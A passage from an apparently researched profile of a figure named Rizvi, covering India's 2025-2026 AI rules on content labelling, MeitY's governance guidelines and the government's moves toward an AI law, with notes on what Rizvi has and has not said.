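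In December 2025, The Dialogue held a closed roundtable on the issue, at which creators, lawyers, brands and platforms objected to "blanket labelling" and asked for rules that vary with risk, according to The Tribune's *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules*. The report came from the organisers' press release, so it is better evidence of The Dialogue's position than of opinion in those industries.

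The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They kept the labels but dropped the 10% minimum and exempted routine editing. They also set what the law firm Freshfields calls "substantially shorter" deadlines for removing content. No comment by Rizvi on the final version has been found.

The same is true of MeitY's non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025, which set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness and "Innovation over Restraint". S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said at the time that the focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible" (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Urvashi Aneja, who runs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told the broadcaster DW that the guidelines did not explain how India would achieve its aims.

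In an interview with PC-Tablet years before chatbots came into general use, Rizvi said India should start with basic national guidelines for all AI activity and let them "evolve into frameworks", while amending existing laws where necessary. The 2025 guidelines fit the first step of that plan fairly well, but he may have changed his mind since the interview.

The government has since moved towards a law. On 9 July 2026 Krishnan said that officials would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper was still delayed on 6 December. Rizvi is not known to have said in 2026 whether India needs an AI law or what it should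 contain.

No statement by Rizvi has come to light on severe AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them to cause mass casualties. The closest is his answer to a question about AI's next five years in the 2018 Crayon Data interview. He said people should be wary of the ethical and legal concerns and refine the technology so that "we control AI's functionality". He didn't explain what kind of control he meant, and went on to predict that AI would become as much a part of daily life as mobile phones.
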